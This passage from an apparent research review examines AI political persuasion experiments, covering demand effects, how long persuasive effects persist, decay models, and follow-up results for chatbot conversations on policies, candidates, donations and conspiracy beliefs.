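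Raising the amount of money at stake is one way to test whether people donate to please the researchers. In the first petition experiment, participants could also donate some of a bonus that the researchers randomly set at £0.50, £1, £2 or £4. The conversation raised donations by 8 pence on average, and by 12 pence among people with the £2 or £4 bonus. That 12 pence is about 4 per cent of the average bonus in that group, close to the 4.9 per cent across all participants, so the effect persisted when people had more money to lose. The test is still weak, because the bonus was at most a few pounds and participants had received it only ten minutes earlier.

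The same limit applies to the £1 donation study by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence over a neutral chat. Demand is a less convincing explanation for the AI's 14.7-pence lead over the canvassers, because they were raising money for the same charity.

Behaviour outside the study is even better evidence. Chmel and colleagues asked people whether they had voted and also checked official voter records, and found no effect of the creators on turnout. But in January 2025, after the payments had stopped, the quiz participants who had followed progressive creators favoured liberal causes over conservative ones in their donations by about 10 percentage points more than either the placebo group or a group that followed nobody.

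Behavioural measures also raised a problem in the petition experiments, because the conditions that changed attitudes most were not the ones that produced the most signatures. The correlation between effects on attitudes and on signing was 0.05 across 15 combinations of model and prompt in the first experiment, and 0.18 across eight persuasion strategies in the second. For instance, telling the model to provide facts about the issue changed attitudes the most but raised signing the least, by 16.2 points, compared with 23.7 points for a strategy that let the model combine every technique.

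If this holds up, a ranking of chatbots by attitude change is a poor guide to which would get people to act. It also conflicts with the review of 317 studies described earlier, in which messages ranked similarly whether researchers measured attitudes, intentions or behaviour. But correlations across 15 and eight conditions are very imprecise, with 95 per cent intervals of about −0.5 to 0.5 and −0.6 to 0.8. Noise in each condition's estimate also pulls the correlation towards zero. Failing to find a link here is therefore not good evidence that none exists.

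Attitude change and petition signing could be weakly linked because they occurred mostly in different people, which would have nothing to do with demand effects. In an exploratory analysis, attitudes changed mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, while signing increased mostly among people who did.

### Does a lasting effect rule out demand?

Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed participants in their attitude experiments five to ten months later and still found an effect of 1.9 points from talking with an AI. They argue that effects lasting for months are hard to reconcile with people saying what they thought the researchers wanted to hear. This is plausible, since a wish to be helpful in one survey shouldn't last that long.

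A demand effect could carry over into the follow-up, which asked the same three questions about each issue that people had discussed. A participant who had shifted an answer to be helpful could remember it and repeat it to look consistent. It seems unlikely that many people could do this accurately after ten months. In the survey experiments by Jordan and colleagues, some participants couldn't correctly report whether their answer had changed within a single survey.

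Remembering which side the chatbot took is much easier than remembering a slider position, and it is enough to produce a demand effect. Someone who recognises the study could guess that the researchers want to know whether the effect lasted, and answer as if it had. If each such person shifted their answer 10 points towards the chatbot's side, 19 in every 100 participants would have to do so to produce the whole 1.9-point estimate. That seems like a lot, especially as most participants had held several conversations on different issues. However, the interval around the estimate runs from 0.4 to 3.3 points, and only 4 in 100 would have to do so to produce an effect of 0.4 points.

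The AI also remained 1.5 points more persuasive than the human persuaders. Participants' general wish to please can't easily explain this gap, because the AI and the humans had argued for the same positions.

The main limit of this argument is that it covers only a small part of the effect. In the conversations that the researchers followed up, the immediate effect was 12.9 points, of which 1.9 remained. Persistence is evidence that those 1.9 points reflected sincere opinions. The other 11 could have been sincere opinions that faded, or partly demand effects that ended with the survey, and the follow-up doesn't show which. The donation study has the same ambiguity. About 4.5 months later, participants received a new £1 to share, and the researchers could no longer detect any effect of the original conversation.

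Persistence also can't show that an opinion would have changed outside an experiment. If being in a study makes people read the chatbot's messages more generously, the resulting change in opinion could still be sincere and last a year.

A disguised follow-up with new question wording would address most of these objections. The existing follow-up was also not preregistered, although the researchers used the same statistical models as for the immediate effects.

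### From vignettes and games to a chatbot that argues

The null results come mostly from people who read a paragraph or played a short game. Mummolo and Peterson give several reasons why demand effects should be small in such studies, but some of those reasons don't apply to overt AI persuasion. Their respondents had to pick the treatment out of a longer survey and work out what the other groups had seen. Someone who has just spent nine minutes hearing the case for a wealth tax, between two identical questions about the tax, has much less to work out. Mummolo and Peterson also point out that online surveys remove the personal contact through which laboratory researchers reveal what they hope to find. A chatbot reintroduces a conversation partner, though participants are unlikely to confuse it with the researcher.

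The evidence about motivation carries over better. Many respondents, including MTurk workers with a reputation for attentiveness, understood the hypothesis but didn't help confirm it until someone offered them money. There is no obvious reason why people on Prolific should be keener to help because the study involves AI. In a study that reports an effect of 9 to 14 points, this evidence is consistent with no demand effect or one of two or three points, but not with one that accounts for most of the result.

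No AI persuasion study seems to have tested for demand effects directly by randomising what participants believe the researchers hope to find. The closest is the second study in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, which had three groups. One received no warning, one received a general warning about AI, and one received that warning plus information about the specific motives of the model they were about to talk to. The warnings gave participants information about the chatbot rather than the researchers. They could also create a demand effect, since participants who read a warning just before a persuasive conversation may conclude that the researchers want them to resist.

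Researchers could test for demand effects directly by randomly assigning people to a persuasive or a neutral chat. They would also randomly tell people either that the researchers expect participants to move towards the AI's position or that they expect participants to hold their ground. With 1,000 people in each of the four groups, and a correlation of 0.9 between first and final answers, the study could estimate how much the stated expectation changes the persuasive effect to within about 1.4 points either way. It would need 4,000 participants, about a twentieth of the number in the *Science* study.

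## How persistence is defined and why survey-experiment effects fade

Persistence is the extent to which a persuasive effect is still measurable after a stated delay. Even a sincere change of mind can reverse within days. Researchers measure persistence with a follow-up survey that asks the same participants the same questions, with no new treatment in between. They still calculate the effect as the difference between the persuasion group and the control group, because everyone's opinions may have drifted in the meantime.

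The retained share expresses what is left as a fraction:

retained share = effect at follow-up / immediate effect

If a conversation moves people 9 points on the day and the effect is 3 points four weeks later, the retained share is a third. Both effects have to be measured in the same people. If the immediate effect was 9 points across all participants but only 6 among those who later came back, and the effect among these returners is now 4.5, they have retained 75 per cent of it. Dividing 4.5 by 9 would give 50 per cent and make a difference in who answered the second survey look like forgetting.

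An effect can retain a high share of its original size and still be small. *Repeated Messaging Increases the Durability of Political Persuasion* reports a study of 2,588 people who received either one or three persuasive messages about climate change. A week later, the effect of one message had fallen to 32 per cent of its original size, while the effect of three was still at 83 per cent. But in absolute terms, three messages were no more persuasive than one. By eight weeks the difference in durability had disappeared, with 6 to 8 per cent of people still persuaded.

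### What a vanished effect can mean

Suppose the persuasion group averages 61 in the first survey and the control group averages 52, but a month later the two groups have the same average. If both are now at 52, people in the persuasion group may have forgotten the arguments, or they may never have changed their minds and only gave higher answers to please the researchers. If both are at 47, an opposing campaign has probably reached them and cancelled the effect. If both are at 61, the persuasion group has kept its new opinion and the control group has adopted it too, perhaps because the same arguments were in the news. The effect at follow-up is zero in every case, so researchers should publish both averages as well as the difference.

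The averages can't distinguish forgetting from a demand effect, but the disguised follow-up described earlier can help. The political scientist Alexander Coppock also raises this problem in *The Persistence of Survey Experimental Treatment Effects*. To test whether later messages cancel the effect, researchers can randomise those messages too, sending some participants a counterargument after a week and others nothing. If the effect lasts only among those who got nothing, the counterargument cancelled it.

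### Half-life and the shape of decay

The simplest model of fading assumes that the same proportion of the remaining effect disappears every day:

E(t) = E(0) × e^(−kt)

E(0) is the immediate effect, E(t) is the effect after t days, and k is the rate of decay. The half-life, the time it takes for half the effect to disappear, is

half-life = ln 2 / k ≈ 0.69 / k

A quarter of the effect is left after two half-lives and an eighth after three. For example, an effect that falls from 9 points to 3 in 28 days has a daily decay rate of k = ln(9/3) / 28 = 0.039, so its half-life is about 18 days.

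This calculation gives an answer even when the model is wrong, because a constant-rate curve can pass through any two measurements of a shrinking effect. So can many other curves. Here are three that start at 9 points and reach 3 on day 28:

| Shape of decay | Day 7 | Day 28 | Day 56 | Day 364 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Constant rate | 6.8 | 3.0 | 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Rate that slows with time | 4.6 | 3.0 | 2.4 | 1.3 |
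| 6 points fade quickly, 3 points stay | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |

(The second row is a power function, 9 × (1 + t)^−0.326. In the third, the temporary part has a half-life of three days.)

Two measurements therefore show how much of the effect is left on the second date, but not whether most of the loss came in the first few days or whether the rest will last. In this example, a survey on day 7 would distinguish the constant-rate model from the other two, but telling those two apart would take a much later survey.

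The choice of curve also makes a large difference with real data. In *How Quickly We Forget*, Hill, Lo and colleagues (2013) matched about 12,000 telephone interviews from the 2000 US presidential campaign with records of the television advertisements broadcast in each respondent's area. The estimated half-life of the advertisements' effect was 11 days with a constant-rate curve and 2 days with a power function. Curves that drop steeply and then flatten fitted slightly better, and the researchers' overall estimate of the half-life is about four days. About 5 to 10 per cent of the effect remained after six weeks, depending on the curve.

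### Considerations that come briefly to mind

People often have no ready-made opinion when a survey asks for one, so they build an answer from whatever they can remember at that moment. Hill and colleagues call this memory-based processing. A message that reminds people of a governor's achievements will raise their rating of the governor, but only while they still have those achievements in mind. Psychologists call such a temporary reminder priming.

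The best-known evidence for rapid fading comes from Rick Perry's 2006 campaign for re-election as governor of Texas. His team let researchers randomise when his television advertisements started and how often they ran in 18 of the state's media markets. *How Large and Long-lasting Are the Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads?* (Gerber, Gimpel and colleagues, 2011) describes the experiment, which used about $2 million of television and radio advertising and daily interviews with roughly 1,000 registered voters. According to *The Persuasive Effects of Televised Campaign Ads*, a summary by the randomised-trials research centre J-PAL, Perry's standing was 4.73 percentage points higher in weeks when the advertisements ran. The effect of one week's advertisements on the next week's opinion was −0.17 points, and no effect remained by the March primary.

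Gerber and colleagues think this pattern fits priming. That is plausible because the advertisement showed Texan landscapes, schools and doctors' offices while Perry spoke of his pride in the state. It gave viewers a warm feeling about him but not much of an argument to remember.

Hill and colleagues found similarly fast decay in the 2006 elections for governor, Senate and House, using a survey of 3,002 people in nine media markets. The half-life was one to two days, with essentially no effect beyond five. But a candidate who ran two advertisements a day against an opponent's one would gain about 2.5 points of vote share on the same day in these races, compared with 0.5 in a presidential election.

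So the bigger effects faded faster. This was also true within the presidential race, where advertisements had a large but brief effect on less educated voters and a smaller, longer one on moderately educated voters. Hill and colleagues suggest that people who care little about a contest are easy to persuade and easy to persuade back because their answers depend mostly on whatever they saw last. If they are right, researchers who rank messages by their immediate effects may pick the ones that fade fastest.

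A short-lived effect can still change an election. Hill and colleagues used county voting results instead of survey answers and found that advertisements from the day before the 2000 election had about 28 times as much effect per viewing as those from the previous 42 days. Many people apparently voted on opinions they would not have held a week later.

Unlike the Texas experiment, this study relied on where campaigns chose to advertise, so other campaigning in the same places could explain some of the effect. Hill and colleagues adjusted for local campaigning in the last two weeks. They also found no effect on the 7 per cent of respondents who watched no television news, which suggests that the advertisements themselves were responsible.

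Campaigns that test messages early can easily misjudge them. Kalla and Broockman warn in a Scholars Strategy Network briefing that voters have often forgotten early persuasion by Election Day.

### Information that outlasts the reminder

Newspaper opinion pieces (op-eds) contain more to remember than a campaign advertisement. Coppock, Ekins and Kirby (2018), in *The Long-lasting Effects of Newspaper Op-Eds on Public Opinion*, recruited about 3,570 people on Mechanical Turk. Most read one of five real op-eds, which took two to four minutes, and a control group read nothing. The op-eds argued for libertarian positions on rail funding, climate change, a flat tax, veterans' health care and Wall Street. The immediate effects ranged from 0.28 to 0.70 standard deviations, or about 7 to 18 points on a slider with a standard deviation of 26.

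The researchers surveyed participants again after 10 days, when 84 per cent responded, and after 30 days, when 69 per cent did. Among people who answered every survey, the effects had roughly halved by day 10. A constant rate of decay would have left an eighth of the original effects by day 30, but they hardly shrank after day 10. This surprised Coppock and colleagues, who called it a "hockey stick" pattern. They suggest that an op-ed both primes people and informs them, and that the priming wears off within days while the information stays.

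Priming and information were not measured separately, so this explanation is a guess based on the shape of the curve. The half of the effect that disappeared could also include a demand effect.

Fact-checks are a difficult case for the idea that information has lasting effects, because they consist almost entirely of information. During the pandemic, researchers showed people in the United States, Britain and Canada either four articles debunking false claims about COVID-19, such as that antibiotics cure it, or four unrelated articles. The fact-checks immediately reduced the perceived accuracy of the false claims by 30 per cent in the American sample and 45 per cent in the British one. By the next survey, weeks later, the researchers could no longer detect an effect in either country. Showing people the fact-checks a second time didn't make the effect more durable.

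A small effect may remain even when it is "no longer detectable". The American results rule out a remaining reduction of more than 0.055 points on the accuracy scale. The initial reduction was 0.227 points, so the retained share was probably below a quarter. In Britain, the remaining reduction could be as large as 0.087 points, compared with 0.248 initially, so the retained share could be up to about a third, which is still less than the half retained for the op-eds.

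Competing messages may explain the difference. According to *Fact-checking can immediately change false beliefs about COVID-19, but only briefly*, a note from the science news service Scimex, the researchers thought the large volume of other news and misinformation about the virus might have overwhelmed the fact-checks. By contrast, most participants who read an op-ed about Amtrak probably read nothing else about rail funding that month. The control group may also have seen the same corrections in the news, which would have closed the gap even if no one forgot anything.

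### Thinking hard about a message

The elaboration likelihood model, which the psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo set out in 1986, offers another reason why some effects last. People who find a topic engaging weigh the arguments they hear (the central route) and tend to store the resulting attitude in long-term memory. People who don't care much about the topic rely on surface features, such as the number of arguments or whether the source seems credible (the peripheral route). Their answers may change just as much at first, but the change is more likely to fade.

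People who have weighed a set of arguments can keep the resulting opinion after forgetting the arguments. Hill and colleagues describe an experiment by Milton Lodge and colleagues in which people read a list of a fictitious candidate's positions and rated him after a delay. Their ratings reflected the whole list, including positions they could no longer recall, so they must have formed an overall judgement while reading and kept it. But when the political scientist Mitchell gave people one new position a week, which is closer to how real campaigns work, the latest position dominated their ratings.

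Dennis Chong and James Druckman found some evidence that persuasion lasts longer in people who are more inclined to think things through. They gave an internet sample strong arguments about urban growth, and three weeks later most of the change in opinion had decayed, except in the small group who scored highest on "need for cognition", a measure of this inclination. Researchers cannot randomly assign that trait, so this group may have differed from the rest in other ways, such as how much they already knew about planning. Hill and colleagues also point out that the wider evidence that strong attitudes persist comes from only a few studies, some of them flawed.

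An experiment in Miami tried to make people think hard, and its effects lasted for months. After the county banned discrimination against transgender people in December 2014, 56 canvassers went door to door to talk with voters about the subject for about ten minutes. They asked voters to explain their views and showed them a video with arguments from both sides. Then they asked voters about a time when other people had judged them for being different, and encouraged them to connect that experience with what transgender people go through. The control group talked with canvassers about recycling, and the researchers followed only the 501 people who came to the door in either group.

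The conversations made people about 10 points warmer towards transgender people on a 0–100 "feeling thermometer". The treatment group was still more accepting than the recycling group in each of four follow-up surveys, the last three months later. The researchers disguised all four as general opinion surveys.

The researchers also tested how the change held up against opposition. In the six-week survey, everyone watched a real campaign advertisement attacking laws like Miami's. Support for the law fell in both groups, but the treatment group stayed 0.40 points ahead on a scale from −3 to +3. By three months the fall had disappeared and the treatment group was still 0.30 points ahead, though the 95 per cent interval around that estimate just includes zero. Because everyone watched an advertisement, its effect could be estimated only by comparing support before and after, without a control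 group.

The researchers say that their design can't show that active thinking made the effect last, because the canvassers combined several techniques and no group had an equally long conversation about transgender people without them. Personal contact alone doesn't seem to be enough to make persuasion last. In a large experiment with volunteers' phone calls in a presidential race, a follow-up 12 weeks later found no remaining sign of persuasion.

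### The sleeper effect

Some persuasive effects grow with time. In the sleeper effect, people who receive a message together with a reason to discount it, such as an untrustworthy source, are more persuaded later than immediately afterward. Kumkale and Albarracín pooled studies of such messages in *The Sleeper Effect in Persuasion*.

The usual explanation is that people forget the source before they forget the arguments. Suppose the arguments add 8 points and learning that a lobbyist wrote them takes off 6, so the immediate effect is 2 points. A month later the arguments still add 5 points, but people rarely think of the lobbyist, so the source takes off only 1. The effect has risen to 4 points, so the retained share is 200 per cent.

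The meta-analysis supports the effect under fairly narrow conditions. Persuasion grew more when both the arguments and the reason to discount them had a strong initial impact. It also grew more when people were able or motivated to think about the message, and when they learned its source after reading it instead of before. The result on timing fits the explanation, since someone who knows from the start that a lobbyist is speaking may dismiss each argument while reading and remember none that could persuade them later.

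Finding no immediate effect from a distrusted source doesn't rule out a later one. This matters less for AI persuaders, because the simple AI labels tested so far have hardly reduced persuasion, so there is little reduction that could fade over time.

An effect can also seem to grow because the researchers changed the question. In Miami, the canvassers' conversations had no visible effect on support for the anti-discrimination law after three days or three weeks, but an effect of 0.36 points appeared after six weeks. The researchers suspected that many people in the recycling group didn't know the word "transgender", so they added a definition to the six-week survey. The effect probably existed earlier but went undetected because half the sample may have misunderstood the question.

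### Why some effects outlast others

| Message | What remained |
| --- | --- |
| Texas television advertisements | No effect a week later |
| Advertisements in 2006 state and congressional races | Essentially nothing after five days |
| COVID-19 fact-checks | No detectable effect weeks later |
| Newspaper op-eds | About half after 30 days, when the study ended |
| Doorstep conversations in Miami | A clear effect after three months, when the study ended |

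Time spent with the message doesn't explain this ranking. Four fact-check articles take about as long to read as an op-ed, and a Texan who watched television every evening for three weeks may have spent more time watching Rick Perry's ads than the op-ed readers spent reading about Rand Paul's flat tax.

The amount of competing information fits the results better. The advertisements and the fact-checks dealt with subjects that people kept hearing about from other sources, while most of the op-eds did not. But the effect of the Miami conversations survived an attack advertisement, so competing information doesn't always erase an effect. The evidence on familiarity with the topic is mixed. Voters knew far more about the presidential candidates than about those for the House, and the effects of presidential advertising were smaller but lasted longer. In the op-ed study, though, people with no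 special expertise moved by as much as 18 points on unfamiliar policies and kept about half of that shift for a month.

Some of the contrast may come from how the researchers measured opinions. Hill and colleagues interviewed different people each day, so nobody could repeat an earlier answer. In the op-ed study, Coppock and colleagues asked the same people the same questions three times, and a wish to appear consistent could have helped preserve the effect. They tried to guard against this by giving half of the participants an unrelated distraction task at the start of the second survey. The fact-check study also questioned the same people repeatedly but found no remaining effect, which suggests that repeated questioning alone doesn't create a lasting effect.

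The studies also measure different outcomes. A preference between two candidates, a belief about antibiotics and a feeling towards a minority may fade at different speeds, whatever the message. To test this, researchers would have to vary one feature at a time and follow everyone for months, as the climate study did with the number of messages. In *Dynamic Persuasion*, Baum, Berinsky and colleagues (2025) ran three multi-wave experiments with partisan media and found that the effect of a short article or video clip can last up to a week. That is longer than the effects of the Texas advertisements lasted and, as far as the study shows, shorter than those of the op-eds, even though op-eds are also short articles with a political slant.

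## How long attitude change caused by AI has lasted

*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) is the best-known early study to follow up on AI persuasion. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, and GPT-4 Turbo then argued against it. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20 per cent on average, and almost none of that reduction had faded two months later. Other researchers have since followed up conversations about policies and candidates, and found that the effects shrank by roughly 40 to 85 per cent after one to ten months.

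### A month after a conversation about policy

In the *Science* study on the levers of political persuasion, Hackenburg and colleagues resurveyed people from their first experiment after one month. They calculated how much of the effect remained using only people who had talked with GPT-4o and answered both surveys. The experiment included two conversations on different issues. The effect of the first fell from 8.80 to 3.17 points on the 100-point scale (95 per cent interval 2.1 to 4.2), so 36 per cent of it remained. The effect of the second fell from 8.99 to 3.75 points (2.9 to 4.6), so 42 per cent remained. Both effects were clearly still present after a month, and the difference between the two percentages could easily be due to chance.

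Other participants had read a 200-word message by the same model. Its effect fell by about half in a month, from 6.05 to 3.00 points. Conversation's lead over the text shrank from 2.8 points to 0.2, a statistically significant drop. The interval around the remaining lead is up to 1.8 points either way, so conversation may still have had some advantage, but on these figures a one-minute text did about as well after a month as a nine-minute conversation.

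The extra effect of conversation may have faded because a chat leaves more arguments fresh in people's minds than a short text does, and people forget most of them. A chatbot that argues back may also give people a stronger cue about what the researchers hope to find, in which case some of the extra 3 points was not persuasion. Both explanations predict the same drop, so these data can't separate them.

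In Chen and colleagues' first experiment, on in-state college tuition for undocumented immigrants, the chatbot's effect faded more slowly. Five weeks later, 3,412 of the 5,198 participants (66 per cent) answered again. The effect on the five-point immigration index had fallen from 0.363 to 0.206, or from about 9 to 5 points on a 0–100 scale. These figures come from the May 2025 preprint of a paper published in the *Journal of Experimental Political Science* in 2026.

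Dividing the later effect by the immediate one gives 57 per cent, the highest figure for any of the political topics. However, the immediate effect appears to cover all participants and the later one only those who returned, so 57 per cent may not be the share of the effect that lasted. If those who didn't return had lost the whole effect, the average across all participants would be 0.66 × 0.206 = 0.136, or 37 per cent of the immediate effect. The later effect is also uncertain, with an interval from 0.143 to 0.269, or 39 to 74 per cent of the immediate effect.

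The same follow-up provides a small test of the sleeper effect. If people had discounted the arguments because they came from a machine and later forgot the source, the chatbots that introduced themselves as AI should have become more persuasive relative to those that claimed to be human. There was no sign of this after five weeks, when the difference was 0.018 points in favour of the chatbots that claimed to be human, with a standard error of 0.038.

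### Presidential candidates and a different measure of persistence

Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, in *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*, 2025), had chatbots argue for candidates in American, Canadian and Polish elections. In the American experiment, one chatbot supported Kamala Harris and another Donald Trump, and more than 2,300 people took part, according to Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters*. Those who talked with a chatbot backing the candidate they opposed moved towards that candidate by 2.3 points in one group and almost 4 in the other. The researchers resurveyed the American participants more than a month later, and 84 per cent returned.

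An effect this small is hard to follow up. If a third of a 3-point effect remains, the researchers have to detect a single point, in a smaller sample than they started with. Lin and colleagues therefore preregistered a different measure, which uses the changes in each person's answers:

(follow-up − first answer) = a + b × (answer after the chat − first answer)

The researchers interpret b as the share of the immediate change that remained at the follow-up. This method detected persistence in 85 per cent of 400 simulated scenarios, while comparing the two groups detected it in 41 per cent. In the real data, b was 0.34 (95 per cent interval 0.23 to 0.44) after adjusting for the first answer, an adjustment the researchers added later. It was still 0.25 when they assumed that everyone who didn't return had gone back to their first answer.

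The trouble is that b can be this large even if the chatbot persuaded nobody. Suppose each answer is a person's settled opinion plus a small random wobble. Someone who put the slider at 48 before the chat and at 52 afterwards has given two equally good clues to their settled opinion, so the best guess for next month is about 50. Half of the 4-point change then appears to have lasted. If wobble is the only source of change, and any two of the three answers correlate at r, the regression with the adjustment for first answers gives

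b = r / (1 + r)

With a correlation of 0.9, b is 0.47, higher than the value Lin and colleagues found. Their simulations couldn't have revealed this problem, because they treated every immediate change as a real effect of the conversation.

Comparing people by their assigned chatbot avoids the problem, since wobble affects both groups equally. By that comparison, 26 per cent of the effect on candidate preference remained, but the remaining effect was not distinguishable from zero. The pro-Harris chatbot's effect on the share who would vote for Harris was 3.1 percentage points on the day and 3.0 at the follow-up. The pro-Trump chatbot's effect on the share who would vote for Trump fell from 2.2 points to zero. This contrast is probably noise, because the intervals around both later figures are about 2.5 points either way and it's hard to see why one effect would last almost completely and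 the other disappear.

*AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, presents the remaining third as evidence against the criticism that the initial shifts were volatile. This evidence is weak, because volatile answers alone would produce a b of this size. The American follow-up is compatible with a quarter or a third of the shift lasting, but also with none of it lasting.

### Five to ten months later

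Hackenburg and colleagues ran the longest follow-up, after experiments comparing AI with debaters, canvassers and laypeople. In September 2026 they invited all the participants to take a new survey. In the three experiments on attitudes, 2,782 people, about 69 per cent of the original participants, answered again. The median delay was ten months for the first two experiments and five months for the third.

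In the conversations with a follow-up, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (interval 0.4 to 3.3), or 14 per cent of its original size. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4 (interval −1.1 to 1.9), which is 5 per cent of its original size and not distinguishable from zero.

People who had talked with an AI were as likely to return for the follow-up as those who had talked with a human. AI's lead over the humans remained when the researchers reweighted the sample and calculated how much selective dropout could have distorted it. The 1.9-point effect comes from a separate comparison with people who had a neutral chat. If the 31 per cent who didn't return had kept none of that effect, the average effect across everyone would be about 1.3 points.

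Repeat participation makes the result harder to interpret, because some people discussed the same issue in more than one experiment. If someone heard the case for a policy in October and again in January, the repetition and the shorter wait before the follow-up would make the effect look more lasting. The effect would look smaller if someone had a neutral chat in one experiment and heard the arguments in the next, because the control group would then seem more persuaded. The net error could be in either direction.

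The researchers reused their preregistered statistical models but had not preregistered the follow-up. This matters because the interval for AI's effect at follow-up starts only 0.4 points above zero, so a small change in the analysis could make the effect statistically insignificant. The immediate effect of 12.9 points is far too large for a small change to do that.

In the donation experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect about four and a half months later on how much of a new £1 people donated. AI's lead over the canvassers had fallen from 14.7 pence to 1.4 pence (interval −2.2 to 5.0).

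This doesn't show that effects on donations fade faster than effects on opinions, because the follow-up would probably have missed an effect of 3 pence, which is 14 per cent of AI's original effect of 21.3 pence. Only 341 people were in the neutral-chat group, and the original estimate had a margin of error of 4.7 pence either way. The follow-up had fewer people.

### The results side by side

Effects in this table are in points on a 0–100 scale unless it gives another unit.

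| Topic and persuader | Delay | Returned | Immediate effect | Later effect | Retained share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conspiracy theories, GPT-4 Turbo | 2 months | – | Belief down about 20% | About the same | Nearly all |
| UK policies, GPT-4o, first chat | 1 month | – | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| UK policies, GPT-4o, second chat | 1 month | – | 9.0 | 3.7 | 42% |
| UK policies, text by GPT-4o | 1 month | – | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |
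| Immigration, chatbot | 5 weeks | 66% | 9.1 | 5.2 | 57% |
| Immigration, video of a teacher | 5 weeks | 66% | 8.7 | 4.9 | 56% |
| Harris or Trump, chatbot | Over a month | 84% | 2.3 to 4 among opponents | Not distinguishable from zero | 26% |
| UK policies, newer AI models | 5–10 months | 69% | 12.9 | 1.9 | 14% |
| UK policies, human persuaders | 5–10 months | 69% | 7.3 | 0.4 | 5% |
| Charity donations, AI | 4.5 months | – | 21.3 pence | Not detectable | – |

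### A constant rate of decay doesn't fit

If AI's effects fade at a constant rate, the GPT-4o conversations have half-lives of 20 and 24 days, or about three weeks, and the immigration chatbot has one of 43 days. For the newer models, taking the delay as ten months,

half-life = 10 × 0.69 / ln(12.9 / 1.9) = 3.6 months

With the interval from 0.4 to 3.3 points, the half-life could be anywhere from two to five months.

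These rates differ too much to be two measurements of the same process. If the newer models' 12.9-point effect had faded at the GPT-4o rate, no more than 0.002 points would have been left after ten months. The immigration chatbot's slower rate would have left only 0.1 points, but the measured effect was 1.9. Some people came back after five months instead of ten, but at the GPT-4o rate even they would have kept less than 0.2 points.

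One explanation is that effects fade quickly at first and then slowly, as the effects of campaign advertisements seem to. A power function, (1 + days)^−a, matches the one-month results when a is between 0.25 and 0.30. It then predicts that 18 to 23 per cent of the effect, or 2.4 to 3.0 points out of 12.9, will be left after ten months. That is more than the 1.9 points Hackenburg and colleagues found, but within their interval.

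The data do not fit a curve that goes completely flat after the first few weeks, like the "hockey stick" in the op-ed study. Such a curve would leave 36 to 42 per cent of the initial effect after ten months, or 4.6 to 5.4 points, but the upper end of the interval is 3.3 points. If the two sets of conversations are comparable, AI's effects therefore keep fading after the first month, but much more slowly.

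The one-month figures may not be comparable with those from the later experiments. The one-month figures come from GPT-4o, which used one of eight persuasion strategies chosen at random. The later experiments used newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, all instructed to concentrate on information. Their conversations were longer, with a median of 14 minutes compared with an average of nine. They also covered only ten policy positions, which the debaters had picked as the easiest to argue. Any of these differences could have made the effects in the later experiments last longer.

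If the half-life was a constant 3.6 months, the newer models would still have had an effect of 10.7 points after one month. If their effects dropped as fast as GPT-4o's and then levelled off, they would have had an effect of about 5 points. Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people only once after the day of the conversation, so their data can't be used to tell which explanation is right. Fast-then-slow decay seems more likely, because the research on advertisements and op-eds also found that most of the loss came early.

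### Do AI's effects fade faster than those of human persuaders?

Hackenburg and colleagues did not find that AI's effects on attitudes faded faster than those of human persuaders. If anything, a larger share of AI's effect remained. One reason to expect faster fading is that AI persuades more than humans do by writing a great deal very quickly, which leaves people less time to examine each claim and think of objections. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that opinions tend to last less well when people have not thought them through.

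The difference between 14 and 5 per cent is too uncertain to show that AI's effects last longer, though. If the human persuaders had also retained 14 per cent of their 7.3-point effect, 1.0 point would have remained, which is well inside their interval of −1.1 to 1.9. AI's lead over them shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5 (interval 0.5 to 2.4). If both had retained 14 per cent, the lead would have been 0.8 points, which is also inside the interval.

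In the immigration experiment, which had a shorter delay, the chatbot kept 57 per cent of its effect and the video of a teacher kept 56 per cent. The text by GPT-4o kept about half of its effect for a month, much like the human-written op-eds. None of this suggests that the effect of an argument fades sooner when AI makes it.

If the shares that last are about equal, whoever persuades more at first will still be ahead later, but by fewer points. A campaign that replaced a mix of human persuaders like the one in these experiments with AI would gain 5.6 points if people voted straight after the conversation and 1.5 if they voted five to ten months later. The campaign could talk to them again, but Hackenburg and colleagues say that researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations sustain an effect or add to it. In the climate experiment that compared one message with three, repetition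 made the effect more durable after one week but not after eight.

### Why conspiracy beliefs may hold better

The shape of the decay curve can't explain why attitude change lasted longer for conspiracy theories than for policies. The power function that fits the policy conversations predicts that about a third of an effect will be left after two months, but Costello and colleagues found that nearly all of the effect on conspiracy beliefs remained.

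One possible reason is that their chatbot responded to the evidence each person had given for the theory. Someone who believes in a plot because of one odd photograph loses that reason on learning that the photograph has an ordinary explanation, and doesn't need to remember the rest of the conversation for the change to last. An argument about rail nationalisation instead adds one consideration to several the person already had, and the old ones come back to mind when the new one fades.

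People also hear more about policies than about most conspiracy theories. Someone who stops believing that the moon landings were fake will probably not hear a new argument for that belief in the next two months, whereas taxes and immigration are in the news every day. The short-lived effects of the COVID-19 fact-checks fit this explanation, because the false claims they corrected were circulating widely at the time.

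Facts alone don't seem to make attitude change last. The newer models made an average of about 37 checkable claims per conversation, but 86 per cent of their effect on policy opinions had disappeared by the follow-up.

The difference could also come from how the studies measured opinions. People who have described a theory they believe in writing and then had a chatbot rebut it will probably remember doing so, and may want to give a consistent answer two months later. They are less likely to remember, or try to match, their answer on one of several policy sliders. To find out whether the topic itself matters, researchers would have to use the same model, kind of participants and delay for both topics.

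A belief that would last if unchallenged may still change when someone argues against it. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), Costello and colleagues had a chatbot argue for conspiracy theories, which increased people's belief in them. The AI then corrected its claims in a second conversation, which reversed the increase. The experiment doesn't show how long the increase would have lasted without the correction.

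## Designing the follow-up survey

A follow-up survey has to detect a smaller effect than the original experiment did, and in fewer people. Researchers therefore need to plan the two together, because the number of people they recruit at the start limits how small an effect they can detect months later.

### How many people to recruit

To compare two groups of equal size, the number of people needed in each is

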